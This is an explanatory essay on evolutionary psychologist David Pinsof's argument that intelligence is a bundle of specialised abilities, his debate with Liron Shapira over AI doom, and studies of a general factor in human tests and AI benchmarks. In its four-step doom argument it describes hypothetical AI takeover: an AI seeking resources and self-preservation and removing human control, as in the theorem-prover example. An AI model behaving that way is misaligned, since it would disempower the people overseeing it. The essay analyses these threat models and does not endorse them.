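# David Pinsof's doubts about a single intelligence axis and his case against AI doom

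## David Pinsof and the argument he disputes

David Pinsof is an evolutionary psychologist, a co-creator of the party game Cards Against Humanity and the author of the Substack blog *Everything Is Bullshit*. He disputes AI doom, the claim that advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who hold this view are often called "doomers", and they state their confidence in it as a P(doom), their personal probability that it will happen.

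Pinsof objects to how doomers think about intelligence. He argues that they treat it as one quantity, so that mice, people and future machines all have a place on a single axis, and a machine far enough along it can beat people at anything. He thinks intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities, each good for one kind of problem in the conditions that evolution or training fitted it to. His objection comes more from psychology, the field he works in, than from computer science.

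### Alliances, status and bullshit

Pinsof received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 2018, and his subject was politics. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2023) argue that people choose their allies first and then defend them with whatever moral principles help at the time, even when those principles contradict each other. A partisan may defend free speech when an ally is talking and call for limits when a rival is. On this account, sets of political beliefs vary between countries and periods because alliances do. The more common view is that political beliefs grow out of abstract values, so that someone who cares about equality supports one set of policies and someone who cares about authority supports another.

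He had tested this idea, alliance theory, in his dissertation, *Evolutionary Origins of Political Ideology* (2018). Using the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, he asked whether alliance theory predicted people's positions on policy disputes better than theories that start from how egalitarian each person is. Pinsof reported that the results favoured alliance theory on every policy he examined. Such survey data can show which theory better fits the pattern of opinion, but they are much weaker evidence of how voters think.

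The blog extends this suspicion of stated reasons well beyond politics. According to Metacast's *David Pinsof — Everything is Bullshit* (2023), it aims to challenge the stories people tell themselves. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense: talk from someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A profile by OSV, which had Pinsof on its podcast in May 2023, summarizes the main ideas, of which status is the recurring one. On this account, people want to be admired, but an obvious bid for admiration backfires, so they have to signal a good trait while hiding that they are signalling it. Someone might show humility to look better than other people, or make a display of not caring what anyone thinks. Sacred values are cover stories that hide the bid for status.

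Pinsof's essay on happiness shows his method, which is to take the reason people give for what they do, ask what natural selection could plausibly have built, and check both against behaviour. He reasons that people who want something learn how to get it and take it when it is available. In his view, people don't treat happiness that way. They read more bad news than good, keep up friendships that annoy them, and get no better at being happy after years of practice. Happiness also lacks the link to survival or reproduction that an evolved goal would need. He concludes that people chase status, sex, safety and the like, and that happiness is what the brain does when things turn out better than expected.

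Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, though. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to truth, so he can be right by luck. Pinsof also insists that such explanations apply to everyone. "You are not exempt from human nature," he tells readers who enjoy diagnosing their political opponents. A sceptic can gain status by debunking predictions of doom, just as a doomer can by making them. A case against AI doom therefore needs an argument about intelligence and AI that would hold up even if every doomer had pure motives.

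### A mind made of many mechanisms

Evolutionary psychologists start from the idea that natural selection favoured ancestors who solved particular recurring problems, such as telling spoiled food from fresh, recognising kin, choosing a mate, and predicting who would side with whom in a fight. These problems have different solutions. Disgust is a decent guide to whether meat has spoiled, but it doesn't help someone judge whether a friend will return a favour. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who did much to found the field, therefore expected the mind to contain many mechanisms, each with its own inputs and rules, rather than the single all-purpose reasoner others had pictured.

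On this view, children still learn a lot, including which people are family and which language the neighbours speak, but they do so with mechanisms that natural selection shaped for those kinds of learning.

One proposed mechanism is close to Pinsof's own research. David Pietraszewski and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied how people unconsciously sort one another by political party. They concluded, as PsyPost reported in *Differences in political opinions engage the brain's evolved circuitry for tracking alliances*, that party differences engage circuitry that evolved to track coalitions. Political parties did not exist when this circuitry evolved, but on this account it responds to them because party members behave enough like the coalitions our ancestors had to track.

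That example lends some support to both sides of the AI dispute. The mechanism looks specialised, as Pinsof would expect, but it also works on material that did not exist when it evolved. Similarly, people do calculus and build rockets, though natural selection did not shape their brains for either. Psychologists disagree about how much of this ability comes from specialised mechanisms working together and how much from something more general. The theory concerns minds that natural selection made, whereas engineers make AI systems by a different process, so findings about evolved minds do not automatically apply to AI.

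### The argument for doom in four steps

Doomers have put their case in many forms. Most versions share these steps:

1. AI will exceed human intelligence, and will probably go on to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Pinsof disputes this step.*
2. Intelligence brings power over the world, so an AI with much more of it than people could overpower them. *Pinsof disputes this step.*
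3. A powerful AI's goals need not be ours.
4. Most goals give a powerful AI reason to remove human control. *Pinsof disputes this step.*

If all four hold and nobody finds a way to give the AI goals that are safe for people, humanity loses control of its future and quite possibly dies out.

Step 1 relies heavily on forecasts. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project. The group expects that, on the current path, an AI able to match an AI company's staff at research will arrive sometime in 2027. Such an AI could then work on its own successor, which would be even better at that research, and so on. Doomers expect this process, called recursive self-improvement, to carry AI past the human level quickly.

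The step also assumes that "exceeds" means something when minds have many different skills. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that it does, but that the skills overlap a great deal. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, nobody can say who is smarter, but if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, refusing to compare them starts to look silly. So step 1 can hold without a perfectly clean axis of intelligence, provided that AI pulls ahead on enough of the skills that matter.

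Step 2 depends on an account of what intelligence does. Liron Shapira, a podcast host who later debated Pinsof, gave one in July 2024, in episode notes that appear in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*. He described the kind of intelligence he cares about as hitting tiny, high-value targets in exponentially large search spaces, and said it is a quantifiable property of algorithms.

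A made-up example shows how the quantity could work. Suppose a plan has 20 moves with 10 options at each, which makes 10²⁰ possible plans. If a million of them reach the goal, a random guess succeeds once in 10¹⁴ tries. The base-2 logarithm of 10¹⁴, about 46.5 bits, measures how far a system beats those odds if it finds a working plan straight away. The calculation doesn't depend on what the goal is, so someone might hope to use it to rank any two minds. But the figure applies to only one search space. A chess engine is superb at searching chess moves and can't plan the seating at a wedding. A high score in one space means power over the world only if the system can also search the others, so whether intelligence is one ability or many is decisive.

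For step 3, doomers appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. On this view, being good at achieving goals does not make a system care about the right ones. Doomers expect alignment, the work of giving AI goals that fit what people want, to fail or at least to come too late.

Step 4 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems would benefit from more computers and could not continue if it were switched off. Because people own the computers and the switch, even this harmless-sounding goal gives the AI a reason to get people out of the way. It need not hate people or even regard them as a threat. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes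 Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who have nothing against ants but put a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be.

The conclusion requires every step, so doubts compound. Someone who gives each step an 84% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a P(doom) of about 50%. Lowering just one step to 20% cuts that to about 12%, so a critic can greatly reduce the estimate with one good objection. However, this calculation covers only one route to doom. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, at a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira defended a case with three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, people won't align the first ones, and even with aligned superintelligence "the equilibrium is lethal". If the last claim is true, humanity could get past step 3 and still lose.

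Published estimates seldom include a breakdown by step, and they often refer to different events. Wennerberg quotes two from 2026. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, misaligned AI stops people from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Shlegeris's estimate covers a broader outcome and a much shorter period, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

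### The debate with Liron Shapira

OSV's May 2023 overview of Pinsof's ideas covered bullshit, status, rationalisation and happiness, but not AI. On 8 August 2024, he appeared on *Doom Debates* to argue against AI doom for an hour and forty minutes.

Shapira, the host, is a tech entrepreneur and a volunteer with PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason more carefully and who took up AI risk early. Many of them read the website LessWrong. His addition to the theory is goal-completeness, his term for a system's capacity to take any goal as input and work towards it. He started the show to make the public aware of what he considers an imminent danger of extinction, and to build a culture of serious debate about it. The show was still small when Pinsof appeared. Judging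 by the order of episodes in Doom Debates' *Sitemap*, it celebrated its first thousand YouTube subscribers around the end of September.

Shapira's guests varied widely. About a month before Pinsof, he debated the economist Robin Hanson. His topic list in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* includes lessons from human evolution and the role of culture in human intelligence, which are close to Pinsof's concerns. When Shapira debates, he looks for what rationalists call a double crux, a claim that both people's conclusions depend on, so that settling it would change one person's mind.

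The conversation turned to Pinsof's P(doom) a little after the fourth minute, but the episode notes give no figure for him. Shapira's was 50% at the time of a debate he released a month later with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose P(doom) was 99.999%. Shapira's was still 50% two years later, as the title of his *Living with a 50% P(Doom)* shows.

Shapira's introduction to the Pinsof episode, also on MyPodcastData, shows that the two men disagreed about the structure of the doom argument as well as its truth. Pinsof, he wrote, sees doomers as making many questionable assumptions and sees himself as poking holes in them. Shapira thinks doom is the "default expectation" for anyone who understands basic things about intelligence. In the arithmetic above, if the four steps are separate assumptions, doubt about any of them lowers the total. If they all follow from a few facts about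 intelligence, as Shapira believes, they are mostly true or false together, and small doubts about each shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. But then his case also depends much more on his being right about intelligence.

Judging by the chapter list, Pinsof and Shapira's longest discussion was a 31-minute stretch near the start, about whether intelligence is one thing and what sets humans apart from other animals. They spent another 17 minutes on economic models of superintelligence and on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. That principle bears on whether a powerful AI would have any use for people. Instrumental convergence came up twice, for about 16 minutes in total, but Step 3, on the AI's goals, had no chapter of its own. They also spent 15 minutes on a "Fermi paradox for animal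 intelligence". The original paradox is that nobody has seen any aliens in so large a universe; the animal version is presumably the puzzle of why human-like intelligence is so rare on Earth if it is so useful.

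## Is intelligence one ability or many?

Pinsof's objection to the single intelligence axis combines four claims:

1. Intelligence is not one thing.
2. Minds do not lie on one scale.
3. An ability works only in its context.
4. No ability serves every goal.

Anyone who thinks the mind is a bundle of specialised abilities has to accept something like all four. They are easy to confuse with each other, but someone could accept the first two and still have a P(doom) of 99%.

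The claim that intelligence is not one thing is about what minds consist of, and knowing that a system has many parts isn't enough to know how much those parts can do together. A hospital, for example, has surgeons, pharmacists and people who keep the generators running, and together they save patients whom none of them could save alone.

Prominent people on the other side of the AI doom debate accept much of the claim that minds can't be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the case for AI risk to a wide audience. Bostrom notes that bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators beat us at arithmetic and chess programs beat us at chess. He reserves his deeper concerns for machines with general intelligence.

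Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, relied on the same claim in a 2017 essay for the magazine, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which is more than most people could manage, and Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also denied that people have general-purpose minds. Even if he is right about all of this, a machine could still outdo people at research, engineering, persuasion and war while being worse than a squirrel at remembering where acorns are buried. Superintelligence in the doomers' sense requires comparing machines with people on many separate tasks, but it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

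The claim about context is a stronger objection to the doom argument. According to MyPodcastData, a listener called Danny put a version of it to Shapira in June 2024. Shapira had described an intelligent AI as an excellent "goal-to-action mapper", something that takes a goal and works out what to do. Danny replied that the American football coach Andy Reid is an excellent one too, but would lose with a team of chimpanzees, schoolchildren or players who didn't want to cooperate. Reid would know just as much, but his knowledge is about professional footballers, so he needs them to win. He could probably learn to coach children, though, if he had a few seasons to practise. So AI's dependence on context would protect people only if AI is slow to learn new contexts or can't enter them at all.

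The claim that no ability serves every goal bears most directly on step 2 of the doom argument, that intelligence brings power over the world. Taken literally, the claim is almost certainly true but too weak to help Pinsof. He needs the stronger claim that the abilities companies build into AI won't add up to the ability to overpower people, or won't work outside the conditions of training.

### A general-purpose machine for goals

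Shapira bases his answer on goal-completeness. He described the idea on 20 December 2023, less than eight months before he debated Pinsof, in a LessWrong post titled *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). No chapter of the Pinsof debate is named after goal-completeness, but when Shapira prepared to debate Robin Hanson in July 2024, he put it straight after the question "Is intelligence many different things, or one thing?" He has since called it perhaps his only original contribution to AI safety research, "albeit a small one".

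The analogy is with a result from the 1930s by the mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. One table makes a machine that adds numbers, and another makes a machine that sorts names. Turing proved that a single universal machine can do the work of all of them. If someone writes a description of the sorting machine on its tape, followed by a list of names, the universal machine works through the description and produces the sorted list. A system that can do the work of any Turing machine in this way is called Turing-complete. Its users can change what it does by changing the description, without building new hardware.

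Early arcade games each had their own circuits, so the board inside *Breakout*, from 1976, could play only *Breakout*. Within a few years manufacturers had switched to general-purpose chips running programs, and the same happened with word processors, microwave ovens and many other devices. Shapira points out that an electric toothbrush now has the same basic architecture as the guidance computer on the Apollo lunar lander. He thinks someone who understood Turing-completeness could have predicted this shift half a century ago, because all these devices turned out to be processing information.

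Shapira defines an AI as goal-complete if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and "outputs actions to effectively steer the future toward that goal". Such an AI could take over any other AI's goal, much as a universal machine can run any other machine's computation. It could play chess like a chess engine, or work on a wedding seating plan from a list of guests and their feuds. Shapira expects AI to converge on this design for the same reason that electronics converged on the computer. He sees people's existing tools as clumsy ways of steering the future towards what they want, and thinks one machine that steers well could replace many of them. In 2023 he regarded GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the furthest step so far towards such a machine, because people could ask it for almost anything in ordinary language. He compared those who dismissed the danger by citing such models' limits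 to someone in 1976 who looked at a *Breakout* board and concluded that no game would ever do more.

Shapira can still accept that people and machines have many abilities. He denies that each ability needs its own machinery. One laptop can run thousands of programs, most of them useful for only one job. He and Pinsof could therefore agree on everything a mind can do and still disagree about whether the mind is one thing.

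Shapira's account of intelligence as search measures how strongly a system steers in one space, and goal-completeness adds the range of spaces it can steer in. Strength and range don't always go together, as one of Shapira's own examples shows. He counts natural selection, like humans, as goal-complete. Natural selection has hit some tiny targets, such as the eye, but nobody can give it a goal, except in the limited sense that a breeder can choose which dogs reproduce.

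### What "any goal" can mean

The first serious objection came from Razied, a commenter on the post, who argued that no system can be good at achieving arbitrary goals because of the no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems show that all search methods perform equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible functions they might have to optimise.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three possible plans, A, B and C, and a goal is defined by which of them would achieve it. Each plan either works or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible goals. A planner may try two plans. If it tries A and B, it fails only on the two goals for which neither works (one where C works and one where it doesn't) and succeeds on the other six. A planner that tries B and C also succeeds on six, and so does one that picks two plans at random. Cleverness doesn't help, because learning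 that A failed gives no information about whether B or C will work.

In the actual world, what happens in one case is usually some evidence about similar cases. If one bridge design collapses, a nearly identical one probably will too, and an engineer who knows this will beat a random guesser on almost every goal anyone would bother to set. Other commenters replied in roughly the same way. Shapira argued that Razied was holding goals to a standard that nobody applies to computation. Most Turing machines, he wrote, produce enormous tapes of near-random digits, and every computer on Earth is hopeless at producing those, yet we still find it useful to call computers universal.

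That is a fair answer to the theorem, but it means Shapira can no longer say "arbitrary". He can claim only a broad range of goals in a world with regular patterns, and the breadth of that range is an empirical question.

His preparation for the Hanson debate also covered AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which handles the difficulty more rigorously. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Because it favours simple environments, it doesn't have to do well on average across patternless ones. This single method covers an unlimited variety of problems, so a fully general intelligence is at least a coherent idea. But AIXI would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Practical systems have to take shortcuts,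 and a shortcut that suits one kind of problem may be bad for another, which is close to what Pinsof thinks about minds.

Razied's second objection was about the word "effectively". He asked whether an AI that acts at random forever is goal-complete, since it will eventually stumble on almost any goal. Shapira agreed that an agent which steers very slowly or weakly becomes a "degenerate case of the concept". He said the term is useful because real agents fall into two clusters. The first contains humans, natural selection and probably AI within a few years, and the second contains other animals and narrow AI. Asked what it means for humans to be goal-complete, he answered that many people "in the smartest quartile" can make plans that score much better than random on a very broad range of goals.

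That answer makes goal-completeness sound like a matter of degree, whereas a processor either is or isn't Turing-complete (ignoring the limits of its memory). If some people have more goal-completeness than others, then a machine can also have a little of it. It might accept every goal but do well at some, badly at others and hopelessly at the rest. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 would have accepted a request to design a Moon mission, but it wouldn't have produced a workable design.

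### Landing on the Moon

People have travelled to the Moon, which is hard to explain if human abilities are narrow. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* uses this kind of example to define general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, even though natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at either.

On a many-abilities account, the Moon landing was the work of many minds. Around 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, including specialists in orbits, fuels and heat shields, and seamstresses who sewed the spacesuits. They used three-century-old mathematics, existing factories and money voted by Congress. Each person used abilities such as picturing objects in space, copying skilled elders and cooperating with a group, which had evolved for other purposes and which culture combined. People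 50,000 years ago had the same brains but not the culture, and could not have started such a programme.

Shapira stresses that almost every way of arranging a few thousand tonnes of metal and fuel fails to take anyone to the Moon and back. NASA, the American space agency, found one that worked within about eight years of President Kennedy setting the goal, after fairly few test flights. Shapira argues that humans, unlike other animals, can represent any goal in a domain as large as the physical universe and often think of useful steps towards it. A chimpanzee flew in a NASA capsule in the 1960s, but no amount of context would have enabled him to design it.

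Suppose a spacecraft has ten components, each with a thousand candidate designs, only one of which works. There are 10³⁰ possible spacecraft, so a random guess would almost certainly fail. But if engineers can test each component separately, they need at most 1,000 tests for each, or 10,000 in all. Choosing the right spacecraft out of 10³⁰ counts as about 100 of the bits introduced earlier, whether one generalist chose it or ten specialists did, each knowing nothing about the other nine components. So the Moon landing is good evidence that people can reach goals far from anything evolution prepared them for, but much weaker evidence that they do it with a single ability. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* leaves the same question open in its definition, because "whatever lets brains do astrophysics" could well be several abilities.

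But someone has to tell the ten specialists that there are ten problems and how the parts must fit together. Breaking a big unfamiliar goal into smaller ones is also an ability, and it works for rockets, cathedrals and vaccines. Anyone who adds it to the bundle as one more specialised ability is adding one with an extremely wide range. One could reply that this ability also depends on context, since project managers need schools, written records and institutions. I find that reply more convincing for people than for machines, because much of the context that made Apollo possible is in textbooks and technical reports, and AI companies train their models on text.

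Pinsof and Shapira spent little time on such cases. The chapter "General Intelligence and Physics" lasted 80 seconds, after their long opening discussion of intelligence, according to the chapter times on MyPodcastData. They then spent seven minutes on the "blind watchmaker", biologist Richard Dawkins's image of natural selection as a designer with no foresight.

### The price of generality

A computer engineer commenting on *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* wrote that general-purpose chips beat specialised circuits partly because they were cheap and reliable, and that an AI that accepts any goal might be neither. He said engineers are wary even of simple chips. One water heater design he had looked at included a thermal fuse in case the chip failed and left the heating element on. In his own products, he chose a basic microcontroller over a full $5 computer whenever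 he could, because it was simpler, less likely to fail and $3 cheaper. He expected engineers to be just as wary of general AI and to cut it down to a narrow version before letting it drive a bus or approve spending.

Shapira replied that he saw no reason to expect a goal-complete AI to be less reliable than a narrow one, and that it would eventually drive the bus better than people or narrower AI. He conceded that specialised tools are sometimes cheaper, such as the chips Bitcoin miners use, which can do nothing else. But he thought a goal-complete AI would often solve problems by designing such tools for itself. In the long run, he expected it to be a compact program that could run on a laptop, since the human brain needs only about 12 watts.

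The brain does show that human-level generality can take few resources to run, though it tells us little about what it takes to build. Turing's analogy is also less helpful here than it looks. Computer scientists have proved that a universal machine can imitate any other with only a modest slowdown, but Shapira's post has no such proof for goals. A system that is adequate at everything could lose to a specialist at each thing that matters, as general processors lose to specialised chips at running today's AI models.

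Shapira's forecast of convergence has nonetheless held up fairly well. Companies now sell single models that write software, translate, plan trips and draft contracts, jobs that used to need separate programs or people. And if a general AI can make or use specialised tools as needed, the cost objection is much weaker. The result would look like a bundle of narrow abilities with a general one selecting which to use. Shapira was still defending a version of the idea in May 2026, when a caller to his livestream asked whether his "Goal Engine" argument was effective.

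### A bundle that beats people at everything

Even if Pinsof is right that intelligence is a bundle of abilities with nothing general in it, a machine could be better than people at every ability in the bundle.

We can give each mind a list of scores, one for each ability. One mind dominates another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Neither a bat nor an accountant dominates the other, because the bat is better at sonar and the accountant is better at arithmetic. A machine with better sonar than the bat and better arithmetic than the accountant, and no worse than either at anything else, dominates both. We can say this without deciding how much each ability matters. Pinsof's claim about scales means that many pairs of minds can't be ranked, but the doom argument concerns one pair, humanity and some future AI, and that pair might be easy to rank.

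The many-abilities view affects how likely AI is to beat people at everything that matters. Suppose that 50 abilities matter and that a future AI has a 90% chance of beating people at each. If one general ability drives them all, so that the AI beats people at either all of them or none, the chance of beating people at all 50 is 90%. If the abilities are independent, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. So on Pinsof's view, an AI that is superhuman at one thing doesn't automatically become superhuman at everything else.

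Still, the half-percent figure understates the risk. The AI in this example beats people at 45 of the 50 abilities on average, and it may not need the other five. Its makers can also see where it is weak and train it there, so the 90% could rise. The many-abilities view is a reason to expect safety only if some ability that a takeover requires stays out of AI's reach, even though companies can try to build it and an AI might be able to pay people who already have it.

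## What tests of people, animals and AI models show

Whether an AI that beats people at some tasks will also beat them at the rest depends on how strongly abilities correlate. Psychologists have measured this in people for more than a century, and in the past few years researchers have begun running the same kind of analysis on AI models.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be quick at arranging blocks to match a picture. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and sets of tests. The correlations are far from perfect, so many people do well on one test and poorly on another.

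Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, g. They give many people the same tests, calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, and find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between people. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4 between every pair, the best weighted sum accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%, of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only 10%, one test's share. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40–60%.

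A person's g score helps predict how well they do at school and at work, and how healthy they are. It depends little on the choice of tests. When researchers compared sets of tests that different teams had put together, the g scores from those sets had correlations above 0.95.

A mind made of entirely unconnected abilities wouldn't produce these results. But another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, pointed out in 1916 that the results don't require a single general ability either. Suppose the mind has no general ability, only 100 small, independent processes, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, which gives them a correlation of about 0.5. Ten such tests produce a g that captures 55% of the variation, well within the range for real people.

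In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues offered another explanation, called mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another develop. A child who reads well picks up more words, which makes maths lessons easier to follow. In a simplified version, each child has separate natural endowments for reading and arithmetic, which are uncorrelated and vary equally between children. Each ability ends up at its own endowment plus 0.3 times the level of the other ability. Across many children, the two abilities then have a correlation of 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55.

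Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes those correlations. Psychometric g is about as well established as anything in psychology, but psychologists still disagree about whether psychological g exists. So Pinsof can accept the test results and still hold that intelligence is not one thing. Mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow, only partly supports his view. If it is right, improving one ability tends to improve the rest, which is much of what people mean when they call intelligence general.

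Tests of g also miss most of what evolutionary psychologists study. Nearly everyone can recognise a face, follow a conversation and cross a crowded room without bumping into people. Correlations depend on differences between people, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree can't correlate with anything. The mind could therefore be full of specialised mechanisms that no analysis of test scores would detect.

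### Mice, bats and other species

Something like g also appears in animals. In a 2003 study that Krakauer cites, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 laboratory mice five learning tasks, including finding their way around and learning to fear a signal. They chose tasks that made different demands on the senses, movement and motivation, so that a problem such as poor eyesight wouldn't make a mouse do badly on all of them. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Mice that explored more also learned faster, so the factor may partly reflect boldness.

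The mouse study is evidence against the idea that animals have only unrelated abilities. But it compared its 56 mice only with one another, so it doesn't show how any of them would rank against a bat. Testing a bat would require different tasks, and a researcher who chose tasks involving sonar would get a very different ranking from one who chose mazes.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that any single scale for all minds would be arbitrary. To build one, someone would have to list every kind of task, decide how much each counts, and add up the results. Another list with other weights would be just as reasonable and could rank the same minds differently.

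This argument works well for comparisons between species, where it supports Pinsof's claim that minds do not lie on one scale, but it is much weaker within a species. When tests correlate strongly, changing their weights hardly changes anyone's rank, which is why different sets of human tests produce nearly the same g. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in describing human skills as poorly correlated, but more than a century of test results suggests otherwise.

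### One number for an AI model

AI researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to account for each model's scores on many benchmarks with a single number. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which ranged from school arithmetic to cybersecurity and understanding videos. That is about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

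Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α controls how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once.

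To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of 83% on WinoGrande. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting, from 2025, has a capability of 2.65, which gives 93%. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, the formula predicts 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. The same gap in capability produces a difference of 10 percentage points on the easy test and 76 on the hard one, so raw scores on one benchmark are a poor guide to how much better a model is.

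The formula fits well. When Ho and colleagues held back some of the scores and predicted them from the rest, they got an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The fit was looser within individual benchmarks, with R² averaging 0.71 among those with more than 25 scores.

The capability numbers, which are based on a mix of tests, also did better than a typical single benchmark at predicting the length of the software tasks each model could complete. Task length here is the time the task takes a person, and it was not part of the data behind the numbers. When the relationship was worked out on about 60% of the models and checked on the others, the R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

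But under the formula, a model with a higher C should always dominate one with a lower C, doing better on every benchmark. Real models break this rule. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on coding. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes a model, but they used one because it was the simplest thing to try.

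For language models, then, Pinsof's claim that minds do not lie on one scale is strictly true but matters less than it sounds. People would be much harder to place on the same scale. Most people solve simple visual puzzles easily but do little better than guessing on PhD-level science questions, while many models have had the opposite profile, so no single value of C could produce both results.

### One factor or several?

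Other researchers have applied Spearman's analysis to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests, and their results differ.

Most studies of language models find a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten benchmarks and reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found a general factor that accounts for about 66%. They thought "achievement" described it better than "intelligence", much as exam results partly reflect what a school has taught.

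In 2023, by contrast, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in data from only 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension had a correlation of 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so even these three tended to rise together. The *ADELE technical blog* connects the conflicting findings to how varied the tests are. A narrow set of tests can miss a factor because none of them measures it.

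The choice of tests probably also explains much of the difference between two other results. Krakauer found that one component captured 90% of the variation in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI used a much more varied set of tests, including computer use and video, and the first component captured about half of the variation. Models score high on a borderline second component if they are good at working through computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced maths. A colleague who saw the list of tests immediately recognised this profile as Claude's.

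In the largest study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks and tested six possible factor structures. They preferred one in which every question draws on both a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size. Most of the specific factors barely changed, although the one for general knowledge also rose.

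Hardy and colleagues also found signs of a trade-off. Training a model to follow instructions raised the factor specific to instruction-following by 1.82 units on their scale and lowered the factor for a test of looser reasoning by 1.03, though the second estimate was much less reliable. If the trade-off is real, it is a small example of companies improving one ability at the expense of another, as Pinsof's view would predict.

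Ranking models by the general factor gave roughly the same order as the public leaderboard, except at the very top. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% remained in the top 1%. So a single scale is useful for separating strong models from weak ones but not for picking the best.

### Why the scores rise together

Release dates can inflate the correlations between AI models' scores on different tests. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything, so including both in a study pushes up every correlation. Similarly, if children aged 4 to 14 took the same tests, the older ones would do better at both spelling and long jump, so the two scores would correlate strongly even if the skills were unrelated. Epoch AI warns that release dates can have this effect on its own figures, which show a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks,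 and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding.

Krakauer tested how much of his result came from release dates. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores over time, then analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still captured 77% of the variation, down from 90%. So models that do unusually well on one benchmark for their release date tend to do unusually well on others, although the exact percentage is uncertain with only 19 models.

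Removing the dates leaves some shared causes in place. At any time, some companies have more chips, data and staff than others, and can use them to improve a model at everything. Test scores across models would then have a large general factor even if each improvement needed separate work.

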